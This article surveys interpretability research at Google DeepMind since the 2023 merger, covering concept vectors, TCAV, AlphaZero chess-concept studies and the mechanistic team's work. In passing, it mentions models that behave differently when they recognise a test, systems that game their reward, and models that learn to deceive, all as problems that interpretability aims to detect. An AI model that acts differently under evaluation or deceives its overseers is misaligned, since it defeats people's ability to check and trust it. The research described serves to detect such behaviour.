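# Concept-based and mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind since the 2023 merger

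## The two groups and the 2023 merger

Interpretability research is the part of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. A neural network is a program that transforms its input by simple arithmetic with a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to bring the network's outputs closer to a set of examples. Because no programmer writes the rules that result, the engineers behind a chatbot or a chess program can see that it performs well and still be unable to explain what happens inside it.

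Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging its Google Brain team with the London laboratory DeepMind. The merged lab has two lines of work on interpretability. One comes from Brain and centres on the research scientist Been Kim, who wants people to learn what a model knows. Neel Nanda leads the other, which comes from DeepMind's work on AI safety. His team studies the internals of language models to find out whether they can be trusted. Here, "concept group" means Kim and her co-authors, though it is not an official name, and "mechanistic team" means Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

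A 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, divides interpretability research into two approaches. Concept-based research works from the top down, starting with a high-level idea that a person cares about and looking for it in the network, while mechanistic research works from the bottom up, starting with the network's own parts. The two groups differ more in their starting points than in their tools, since both rely on the same few elementary operations.

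### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A network processes an input in layers, and each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. Nanda told Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025 that researchers can see every parameter and every activation, but "we just don't know what any of it means."

As a toy example, suppose a layer has only two numbers, rather than the thousands in a real one, and a researcher feeds the network three French sentences and three English ones.

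| Sentence | First number | Second number | 2 × first + second |
|---|---|---|---|
| French A | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| French B | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| French C | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| English A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| English B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| English C | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Neither number alone separates the languages, because a first number of 2 occurs in both, and so does a second number of 1 or 2. But the French sentences average (3, 2) and the English ones (1, 1). Subtracting the English average from the French one gives (2, 1), a direction in the space of activations that points from English towards French. Multiplying each sentence's two activations by the matching entries of (2, 1) and adding the results gives the score in the last column, which is at least 7 for every French sentence and at most 4 for every English one.

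Adding a cut-off at 5.5 gives a linear probe, a detector that uses only a weighted sum and a threshold. It classifies a sentence as French when *w · h + b* > 0, where *h* is the vector of activations, *w* is the direction (2, 1) and *b* is the constant −5.5. A new sentence with activations (2, 2) scores 6, just above the cut-off, so it counts as French. In practice, researchers usually find *w* and *b* by training on many labelled examples.

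When the property is a concept that a person chose and illustrated with examples, the direction is called a concept activation vector, the basic tool of Kim's group. *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (Schut, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis by a former intern of Kim's, defines the vector for a concept *c* at a layer *l* as the one a linear classifier learns when trained to separate that layer's activations on inputs that contain the concept from those on inputs that do not.

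A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it, since the later layers might ignore the French arrow. Steering is the usual way to check. Adding the arrow to the activations of English sentence C changes them from (1, 1) to (3, 2), the French average, and the rest of the network then runs on the new numbers. If the continuation comes out in French, the later layers respond to that direction. Subtracting the arrow pushes the activations away from French. One can also delete the part of the activations that lies along the arrow. For (3, 2), that means subtracting 1.6 times (2, 1), which leaves (−0.2, 0.4) and a probe score of zero.

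A large enough steering push can take the activations to values that no real input would produce, so a change in behaviour shows only that the direction can influence the output, not that the network normally works that way. Steering can still be useful in very crude form. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda described a case study on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Subtracting the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts worked in that case.

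### The merger of April 2023

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, announced on 20 April 2023 that DeepMind and the Brain team, until then part of Google Research, would form one unit. In a note published that day, he said that combining them into one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI." Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, called the change Google's latest move to keep from falling behind in the AI race, and The Next Web wrote that the two camps had developed an internal rivalry.

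Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became chief executive of the new unit. Jeff Dean became Google's Chief Scientist, serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reporting to Pichai. His first task was a series of large models that handle several kinds of data. Hassabis wrote in his message to staff that Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership under Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would also lead a new Scientific Board to oversee research direction (Google DeepMind, 2023).

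Google Research continued under James Manyika, keeping its work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and "responsible AI". Some of Google's work on the social side of AI therefore stayed outside Google DeepMind. Kim's group moved to the new company because the group was part of Brain.

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned interpretability in his note. Both wrote about capable general systems and the products that would follow from them, so bringing two interpretability groups into one organisation seems to have been a by-product of the merger. Neither note required the groups to work together.

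### Been Kim and the concept group

Kim studied mechanical engineering at Seoul National University before taking a doctorate in computer science at MIT, and by early 2023 she was a staff research scientist at Google Brain. Her team there was called Deep Understanding, at least informally. Schut, then a visiting student, thanks "Been Kim and the Deep Understanding team" and mentions Emily Reif, Robert Geirhos, Zi Wang, Greg Yauney and Blair Bilodeau in particular, though not all of them were necessarily members.

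A month before the merger, Kim told students in a guest lecture at Stanford, "My dream is to learn something new by communicating with machines." In the lecture, *Model Interpretability & Editing*, Kim (2023) asked them to treat an AI system as a colleague who is very good at something but rather strange, with different values and a different experience of the world. Her example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its move 37 turned the game, and a professional commentator found it so odd that he fell silent. Nobody could ask AlphaGo how it had known the move was good.

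She drew the problem as two overlapping circles, one for what humans can represent and one for what machines can. "This dog is fluffy" lies in the human circle, while Move 37 lies in the part of the machine circle that humans have not reached. Conversation needs overlap, so the programme aims to enlarge it by teaching people new concepts and building machines that communicate better. Schut's thesis adopted this picture and called the target M − H, the machine's knowledge minus the human's.

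The connection to safety is indirect. Kim remarked that finding out a system's true goal, for instance when it games its reward, also requires a meaningful conversation with it, and that solving her problem was therefore "a superset of solving AI safety". The lecture gives no further support for this claim. One objection is that a person could learn a great deal of chess from a program that was hiding something else. The remark does show that Kim saw her work as related to safety.

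Much of the lecture concerned failure. Before anyone can learn from a machine there must be tools that estimate what it knows, and Kim (2023), in *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines*, the slides for the talk, listed three reasons why the tools of the day left a gap: researchers start from wrong assumptions, the tools do not do what their users expect, or the machine's knowledge is beyond human understanding. Her evidence was mostly of the second kind. Saliency maps, which give each pixel of an image a number for its importance, came out almost the same for a trained network and an untrained one. Her group then proved a limit on a popular family of such methods, including two called SHAP and integrated gradients. Used to infer how a model behaves near a single input, they satisfy

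p(true positive) ≤ 1 − p(true negative).

The inequality means that the methods can do no better than random guessing. Someone who ignores the evidence and answers "this feature matters" with a fixed probability *p* gets a true positive rate of *p* and a true negative rate of 1 − *p*, which is exactly the boundary.

Kim and her colleagues also studied ROME, a 2022 technique for rewriting a single fact inside a language model. ROME's inventors first traced where the model stored the fact, then edited it there. Kim's team found that tracing peaked within the layers edited by ROME's successor for only 47% of the facts they tested, and that tracing results had almost no correlation with how well an edit worked. The choice of layer explained 94% of the variation in success, so the location of the fact was nearly irrelevant to whether the edit succeeded.

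Nanda later used the same paper as a warning in his conversation with Wiblin. An edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may leave the old record intact and add a much stronger one. As a symptom of this, he noted that the edited model may answer Rome when asked where Barack Obama was born, if the prompt also mentions the tower. Kim and Nanda criticized ROME differently, but both questioned what a successful edit proves about how the model stores knowledge. Kim was already making her criticism in public in 2023, while the two still worked for separate laboratories.

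### The mechanistic team

DeepMind had safety teams well before the merger. In a May 2022 hiring notice, it described two of them, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, as parts of a larger group, Technical AGI Safety (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability). The earliest firm evidence of an interpretability team working on language models dates from 4 February 2023, when the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Nanda as about to join "the language model interpretability team at DeepMind". So the team already existed when Brain and DeepMind merged eleven weeks later, and Nanda did not found it.

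He had previously worked under Chris Olah at Anthropic and done independent research. According to the introduction to a second podcast episode by Wiblin, he joined expecting to be an ordinary researcher and took over when the team lead stepped down, though he had no management experience. The same introduction mentions his "four years at Google DeepMind" as of July 2025, which cannot be right if he arrived in early 2023.

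Nanda described his subject differently from Kim. On AXRP, he compared it to reverse engineering a compiled program, which only a machine can run, to recover its source code. The aim is to learn which algorithms a single trained network runs between input and output. He wanted this because he expected programs to reach or exceed human-level intelligence, and thought it might be hard to tell whether such a system was behaving well because its goals were good or because it had learned to deceive.

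He also ranked the possible benefits. He thought it would be reasonably useful if a large team could examine one system for two years and notice that something was wrong. It would be more useful to reach a verdict on deception within a day, and beyond that, to have automatic checks that other safety researchers could run on their methods. He acknowledged that understanding networks can also help people build stronger ones. His example was a new type of network that his work with Anthropic colleagues may have inspired. Its designers had compared it with a mechanism described in that work. He called this by far his strongest guess for how his work could do net harm.

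Kim and Nanda differ on who is meant to understand the model. For Kim, it is someone who learns from it, such as a chess player or a scientist, and the new knowledge is itself the benefit. In 2023, Nanda had in mind someone closer to an auditor, who must decide whether a system is safe to release. A concept that no human holds yet would be valuable to Kim's learner but quite possibly a warning sign to Nanda's auditor.

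By April 2024 Google DeepMind's mechanistic team was describing its purpose in much more technical terms. The two main goals in its progress update that month were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and "to do further basic science" on them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set, in the hope that each unit stands for something a person can name. The safety purpose still appeared in descriptions of the company's wider safety work. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) listed interpretability as one of three "big bets" of the preceding year and a half, and described it as "a potential enabler" for the other safety work. The other two bets were better human supervision of AI systems and tests for dangerous abilities.

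Google DeepMind's safety team judged interpretability methods by what they made possible, a standard that later counted against autoencoders. In a recruitment post from the first half of 2025, the team announced a new subteam for "applied interpretability", to put methods based on model internals into production systems, and mentioned that it had recently given autoencoder research a lower priority after disappointing results. The team acknowledged that most definitions of interpretability involve translating a model's concepts into human ones, and that some of its favoured techniques, such as probing, do not. This separates its approach sharply from Kim's programme. The team was content to use whatever worked on the internals, provided that it beat simple alternatives such as rewriting the prompt.

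Nanda's own hopes changed in the same period, which Wiblin summarised as a shift from a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal". According to his profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Nanda grew more pessimistic about ambitious reverse engineering in the middle of 2024.

In April 2025 the safety team also published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which its leaders still recommended a year later as the best statement of their overall vision. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind* reproduces an author list of thirty names, which includes Nanda and his colleagues Arthur Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan but not Kim. An author list proves little by itself, but this one fits the other evidence that the company's plan for severe risk drew on the mechanistic team for its interpretability expertise.

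### Contact before the merger

The two companies had already collaborated on interpretability before the merger. A 2021 study of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, had authors from both, including Kim and Tom McGrath, who worked at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023. McGrath's biography on the MATS page *Thomas McGrath* lists interpretability work on both AlphaZero and language models, so at least one person at DeepMind had done both kinds of work before the merger.

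Schut also had ties to both groups as a student. Kim mentored her during an internship and afterwards. Ulrich Paquet and his team hosted her at DeepMind, which helped fund her doctorate, and she thanks McGrath and Hassabis among her collaborators. Her final study extracts new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and teaches them to grandmasters, realizing Kim's 2023 dream.

These ties were between Kim's group and the DeepMind researchers who studied game-playing programs. They are weaker evidence of contact with the language-model team that Nanda joined. McGrath is the obvious link, and he left within months of the merger.

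### Positions in 2026

Nanda still leads his team, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), which calls the area Language Model Interpretability. The area's purpose is now to understand models scientifically in order to make them safer, for example by auditing them for bad intentions or improving the monitors that watch them in use. The MATS profile *Neel Nanda* lists him as a senior research scientist. McGrath is chief scientist of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up he co-founded, and was writing for its blog in February 2026. Goodfire advertises that its staff include founding members of Google DeepMind's interpretability effort. Kim was at Google DeepMind in 2025, when she wrote a paper with Nanda and other colleagues, but that does not establish where she works now.

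In 2024 the mechanistic interpretability team was a subteam of AGI Safety & Alignment. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led that group, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor, and it belonged to a wider safety organisation under Dragan. According to the 2025 recruitment post, Conmy ran the applied subteam day to day, its members formally reported to Nanda, and the two set its direction with Shah.

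These documents contain no counterpart for Kim's group. Shah and his co-authors did not mention her in either summary, which suggests that her group sat outside the safety organisation, though a summary of one team's work is weak evidence about the rest of the company. The merger notes do not name her superior. Neither the merger notes nor the safety summaries give a separate budget or headcount for interpretability. The nearest figures are growth rates for the whole AGI safety team, 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024, and the applied subteam's planned starting size of two, Conmy and one new hire.

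## Concept vectors and teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Much of the concept group's work grew out of Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for image classifiers that Kim and her colleagues presented in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a limitation of saliency maps, which score single pixels. Someone checking a network that recognises doctors in photographs may want to know whether the concept "woman" affects the answer, but no particular pixel stands for "woman". TCAV measures the concept's effect with a score between 0 and 1. The user supplies the concept after training, as a set of example images, so the people who built the network need not have thought of it.

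### TCAV step by step

A researcher might want to know whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras. She collects photographs of striped things, such as shirts and awnings, and a second set of random photographs. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary in the space of activations and points to the striped side. If each image had only two activations, *a* and *b*, the boundary would be a line. For the line *a* + 2*b* = 6, the perpendicular vector is (1, 2).

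Up to this point TCAV is an ordinary linear probe. The next step brings in the network's output. For each zebra photograph, the researcher computes the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations. The gradient lists how fast the score would rise if each activation went up a little. Its dot product with the concept vector measures how sensitive the zebra score is to stripes in that photograph:

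*S(x)* = ∇*h(f(x))* · *v*

*f(x)* stands for the activations of photograph *x* at the chosen layer, *h* for the part of the network from that layer to the zebra score, and *v* for the concept vector. If *S(x)* is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S(x)* is positive.

The table shows this calculation for ten invented zebra photographs. The last two columns repeat it with vectors unrelated to stripes.

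| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Product with stripes (1, 2) | Product with random (2, −1) | Product with random (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.5) | 1.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| 5 | (−0.5, 0.4) | 0.3 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| 7 | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
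| 8 | (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.3 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| 9 | (0.2, −0.4) | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 10 | (−0.6, 0.1) | −0.4 | −1.3 | 0.7 |
| Share above 0 | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Eight of the ten products with the stripes vector are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. That number means little by itself, because any vector produces some score. The researcher therefore trains more classifiers to separate one batch of random photographs from another, and computes TCAV scores for the resulting random vectors. In this example, those scores are 0.4 and 0.6. Stripes count as relevant only if their score differs reliably from the scores of random vectors. Two random vectors are too few to establish this, since a third might lie close to (1, 2) and also score 0.8.

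The score counts signs and ignores sizes, so photograph 6, with a product of 0.1, counts as much as photograph 2, with 1.2. It also describes only the effect of a very small push. The most important limit for later work was that users can test only concepts they have already thought of. At the end of *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim and her colleagues proposed looking for automatic ways to identify concepts in future work, and suggested that studying a network that outperforms people might help people improve.

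### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

The group studied AlphaZero, a chess-playing system that combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the game's result. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The network learns from self-play, without human games, to predict the search's move choices and who wins.

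In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's neural network. Their coauthors included Kim and Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They reasoned that if the network's activations had no relation to human concepts, further attempts to understand it would probably not be worthwhile.

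They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. For example, one concept is 1 if the side to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with separate functions for king safety, piece mobility and other features. They wrote another 116 for features such as pins, forks and pawn structure. Then they drew 100,000 games from a database of human play, computed every concept for the positions in them, and recorded AlphaZero's activations on the same positions.

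For each concept, at each layer and at many points in training, they fitted a separate probe by choosing the weights *w* and constant *b* that minimise

(1/N) Σ (*w · z* + *b* − *c*)² + λ(|*w*|₁ + |*b*|)

where *z* is the vector of activations for a position, *c* the true value of the concept, and |*w*|₁ the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. The last term penalises large weights and forces most of them to zero. A layer of AlphaZero has 16,384 activations, and with that many numbers available an unrestrained probe could fit accidental patterns. The team scored each probe on 30,000 new positions by *r*², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts they rescaled accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0.

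The results for each concept form a grid of layers against training steps, which the team called a what-when-where plot. The grid includes two controls, the raw board at layer 0 and a network with random parameters at step 0. The random network is needed as a control because even without training it represents the board with many more numbers, which can make a concept easier to read off. As a third control, probes were trained to predict random labels, and they scored zero everywhere.

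For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then climbed quickly. In the trained network, they rose over the early layers and levelled off at around layer 10. From 64,000 steps onward, a probe after ten layers could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an *r*² above 0.75. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, so the network does some lookahead even without search. Several pawn concepts scored near zero, possibly because the sparsity penalty limits a probe to a few activations and there are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

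In all 12 extreme errors where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish uses separate code to search such exchanges to the end, so its evaluation function can ignore them. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to allow for what comes next.

The team also asked which concepts best predict AlphaZero's evaluation. When they used only the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece, after 128,000 training steps the weights settled near the values that beginners learn, with a queen worth about nine pawns. With Stockfish's broader concepts, material and space mattered first, and king safety, threats and mobility became important later. Before seeing the other results, Kramnik found a similar order by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different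 stages of training. He attributed the difference between the 16,000-step and 32,000-step versions to better handling of material, and the next improvement mainly to king safety.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), a journal version, compared this development with the history of human chess. Early recorded games nearly always open with the king's pawn, and players broadened their choices over the centuries. AlphaZero began with all first moves equally likely and narrowed them down. Retraining it from a different random start sometimes changed which moves it favored. Masters regard two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening as about equally good. Two of four training runs gave more than 85% of the probability to one reply, and the other two runs gave more than 85% to the second. The concept plots looked much the same on a second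 run, so the concepts seem to be more stable across training runs than the opening preferences.

### Present and used

McGrath and his co-authors gave several reasons why a successful probe does not show that the network relies on the concept.

In information-theoretic terms, the board already determines the value of every concept, so no layer can add information about one. A layer can only rearrange the information so that a simple calculation can extract it, just as decrypting a photograph makes it easier to view without adding anything to it. *r*² measures how much a weighted sum of the layer's activations could extract, but not whether the later layers extract the same thing.

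Their own data contain a likely example of the gap. Stockfish has a term called imbalance, which values particular combinations of pieces. A probe can read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs. When the team predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from six Stockfish concepts, imbalance received almost no weight. The network may compute it as an intermediate result and then discard it, or the later layers may store it in a form that weighted sums can't recover. Someone who probed only an early layer might have concluded that imbalance contributes directly to AlphaZero's evaluation. The weights in the six-concept prediction are also correlations, so they make a direct role for imbalance unlikely but don't rule it out.

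Another reason is that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. A probe for "the queen can be captured" could respond to some other feature that usually occurs alongside a vulnerable queen. Testing on new positions does not expose this, because the two usually occur together there too.

Changing the concept and observing the output would give better evidence, but this is hard to do in chess. If a queen is pinned, meaning that it cannot move without exposing its own king to check, nobody can make it safe and leave everything else on the board unchanged. Steering would test whether the network uses the part of its activations linked to the concept, but the altered activations may not match any real position. TCAV's gradient avoids such large changes and involves the output, so it gives some evidence that the network uses the concept. McGrath and his colleagues used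 only probes and described their measurements as correlation.

### Finding concepts that people lack

Every concept in that study came from people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), including Kim and McGrath, searched AlphaZero for ideas that nobody had written down. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives a fuller account.

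They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that learning it helps someone do a task, and "unit" means that it contains nothing superfluous. They also assume that each concept is a single direction in the activations, and they accept that this may miss concepts stored in other ways.

The labels come from AlphaZero's search. At any position the search explores many continuations and prefers one, so each preferred line of play can be set beside lines that it considered and rejected. Something about the preferred line made it better, and Schut and her co-authors look for a direction that captures that something. They solve

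minimise |*v*|₁ subject to *v · z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v · z*⁻ₜ for every depth *t* up to *T*

where *z*⁺ₜ holds the activations *t* moves into the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ those *t* moves into a rejected one. The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. Minimising |*v*|₁, the sum of the sizes of the entries, keeps the vector sparse, which is how the authors put "nothing superfluous" into mathematics. The problem is convex, which means that it has no false bottoms in which an algorithm could get stuck.

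For example, suppose the preferred line has activations (3, 1) after one move and (4, 3) after two, and the rejected line has (1, 2) and (2, 2). The first number is higher by 2 in the preferred line both times, while the second is lower by 1 and then higher by 1. A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as they stand, so this example also requires the preferred line to score at least 1 higher than the rejected line at each step. The smallest vector that meets this requirement is (0.5, 0). It ignores the second number, whose difference changes sign, and keeps the first, which is consistently higher in the preferred line.

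Many vectors can satisfy the constraint from a single pair of lines, so the team added rejected lines that follow the preferred one for its first few moves and then branch off. For plans meant to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They dropped pairs that the search rated about equal, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. To find positions more likely to contain new ideas, they compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 Elo points apart in playing strength and kept the positions where the two chose different best moves.

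To decide which layers to search, the researchers compared the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activations on positions from grandmaster games, and counted how many independent directions each set spans. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. At layer 23, in the part of the network that selects moves, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw boards from human games spanned slightly more directions, 730 against 728, so a greater variety of positions in AlphaZero's games does not explain the gap. The researchers treat the gap as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge people lack, which they call M − H. This evidence is fairly weak on its own, because the difference is only about 5% at layer 19, the network that processed both sets was trained on games like AlphaZero's own, and a direction that human games do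 not reach need not be a concept in any useful sense.

The 2023 preprint also includes an amplification test meant to check whether the network uses a concept that its activations contain. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, linked the method to research on monitoring and controlling AI systems through their activations.

### Filtering by teachability and novelty

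The optimisation yields many vectors, but some fit only a single position or restate what players already know, so Schut and her colleagues applied two filters.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers collected prototypes of each concept, meaning positions in which the concept vector again separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. To get a student that knew chess but not the concept, they chose the latest version of AlphaZero saved during training that agreed with the finished network on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. They trained this student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

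Any lesson from a stronger player might help a student, so a control group of students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students who practised on the prototypes did much better than the control group on unseen prototypes of the same concept. Fifty passes over a small set brought them to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach by self-play. They also did better than the control group on random positions, so part of what they gained was not specific to the concept.

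The novelty filter compares two ways of rebuilding a concept vector. From the activations on human games the researchers extract a set of basis directions, *u*ʰ, and from those on AlphaZero's games another set, *u*ᵃ. Then they combine the first *k* directions of each set to come as close as possible to *v*. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

min |*v* − Σ βᵢ*u*ᵢʰ|² − min |*v* − Σ γᵢ*u*ᵢᵃ|²

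A positive score means the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept better. The team kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, 24 of 1,000 candidates would pass the teaching test, and 17 or 18 of those would also pass the novelty test.

The score doesn't measure whether any player already knows the idea, so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom play would look new. Schut and her co-authors accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since a new idea usually combines familiar ones. They remark that a truly novel concept may need a new word, but they did not try to coin any. To get some sense of what a vector meant, they graphed its relations to concepts that people had labelled. One vector was connected to gaining space and to recapturing pieces.

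### Four grandmasters

The last test was whether four grandmasters could learn the concepts. Schut and her colleagues describe them as current or former world champions in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two shared a concept, so the study covered 13 in all.

First, each player solved four puzzles per concept without help. The players then saw the same puzzles with the continuation that AlphaZero's search had preferred, but with no verbal explanation and no label showing which puzzles belonged together. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers had divided the puzzles randomly between the first and last rounds, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

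Two puzzles from the same concept illustrate the material. In the first, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero put the bishop two squares further on, where a black pawn could attack it, and then withdrew it to the grandmaster's square. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the shelter of Black's king, though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, against the usual rules of thumb, and has the better position. If the pawn had not moved, White would be losing. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn right beside its own king, a plan the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

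Every player's score went up.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6% |

The changes are in percentage points. The fourth, 6 points, seems to be an error, because going from 6 of 16 puzzles (37.5%) to 7 of 15 (46.7%) is a rise of 9 points. One extra puzzle out of 16 would give a rise of 6 points. Together, the four players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

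### How much the scores can show

The change is large for players at this level, but the sample is very small. Only the first player's result would be surprising on its own. If that player's 24 puzzles had all been equally hard and the lesson had had no effect, the chance that all five solved puzzles would fall in the final round would be about 1 in 54. The fourth player solved one more puzzle than before.

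Schut and her colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error is too small for their counts, at least if they computed it across concepts. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The two falls cost at least one puzzle each, so the eight rises must add up to at least 13. Even if those rises were as equal as possible, with five of two puzzles and three of one, the standard error would be about 0.3. The average would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero. The counts therefore point to a real improvement between the two rounds, but with much more uncertainty than reported, and they don't show what caused it.

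No grandmaster took both the first and final rounds without the lesson in between. By the final round, a player had already worked through a dozen or more hard puzzles of the same kind and might have improved through practice alone. The experiment with student networks guarded against a similar problem by including students that studied random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. A matching human control would show some players AlphaZero's answers to unrelated positions and then give them the same final puzzles.

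The paper also considers whether the lesson may have primed the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them the particular concepts. It argues that players this strong look for such moves all the time and are less easily primed than weaker ones. That seems a fair answer to the idea that the lesson only made the players more alert, but it is less convincing against the possibility that they learned AlphaZero's general preferences. The paper notes that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. Players who had just studied a dozen of its solutions could pick up both habits and apply them to the next dozen. They would still have learned something worthwhile from a machine, but this would not show that the 13 vectors stand for 13 separate ideas. The scoring cannot distinguish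 learning the concepts from learning these preferences, since it rewards agreement with AlphaZero however the player arrived at the move.

Differences in puzzle difficulty are another concern. Dividing the puzzles randomly prevents systematic bias, but each round had four puzzles per concept, so one or two easy ones could account for a change in score. The paper lists puzzle difficulty among the factors that may have influenced the scores, along with how teachable each concept is and players overthinking.

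Schut and her colleagues defend the small number of players by arguing that knowledge beyond the human frontier may be learnable only by people already at that frontier, and there are few of them. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one. They gave each player different concepts in order to try as many as possible, because they could not tell in advance which ones people would be able to learn. Because only one player studied each concept, no result for a concept has been repeated, even within the study.

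The players' comments are useful because a score cannot show whether an idea is new to an expert. They described moves as clever and new, and one called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot." These remarks are good evidence that the method finds positions where AlphaZero plays in ways the best human players do not expect. They are weaker evidence that the positions grouped under one vector share an idea, because the players never learned how the researchers had grouped them. The researchers acknowledge that what the two puzzles with the bishop and the pawn have in common is not immediately clear.

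Outsiders can check only part of the study. AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the researchers withheld the players' individual solutions to protect their privacy, but they published every puzzle. Another team could give those puzzles to strong players who had not seen them, showing half the players AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles on the same concept and the other half its solutions to other positions. The original study lacks this comparison.

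## Teaching a language model new words for its concepts

In the chess study, Schut and her co-authors extracted unnamed concepts from a program that cannot discuss them. A language model works on text, so a person could use a name for one of its concepts in a question. Kim pursued this idea with her colleagues Robert Geirhos and John Hewitt. According to Hewitt's Stanford page, he became a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind in August 2024, the month his time as a doctoral student ended.

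### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need neologisms, or new words, to understand and control AI systems. They start from Kim's two circles. The chess study is their best evidence that machines have concepts of their own, but they expect human and machine concepts to differ even in the overlap, where the same label seems to fit both. For example, in 2017 OpenAI found a single activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, to remind researchers that the model's concept probably differs from the human one in ways they have yet to work out.

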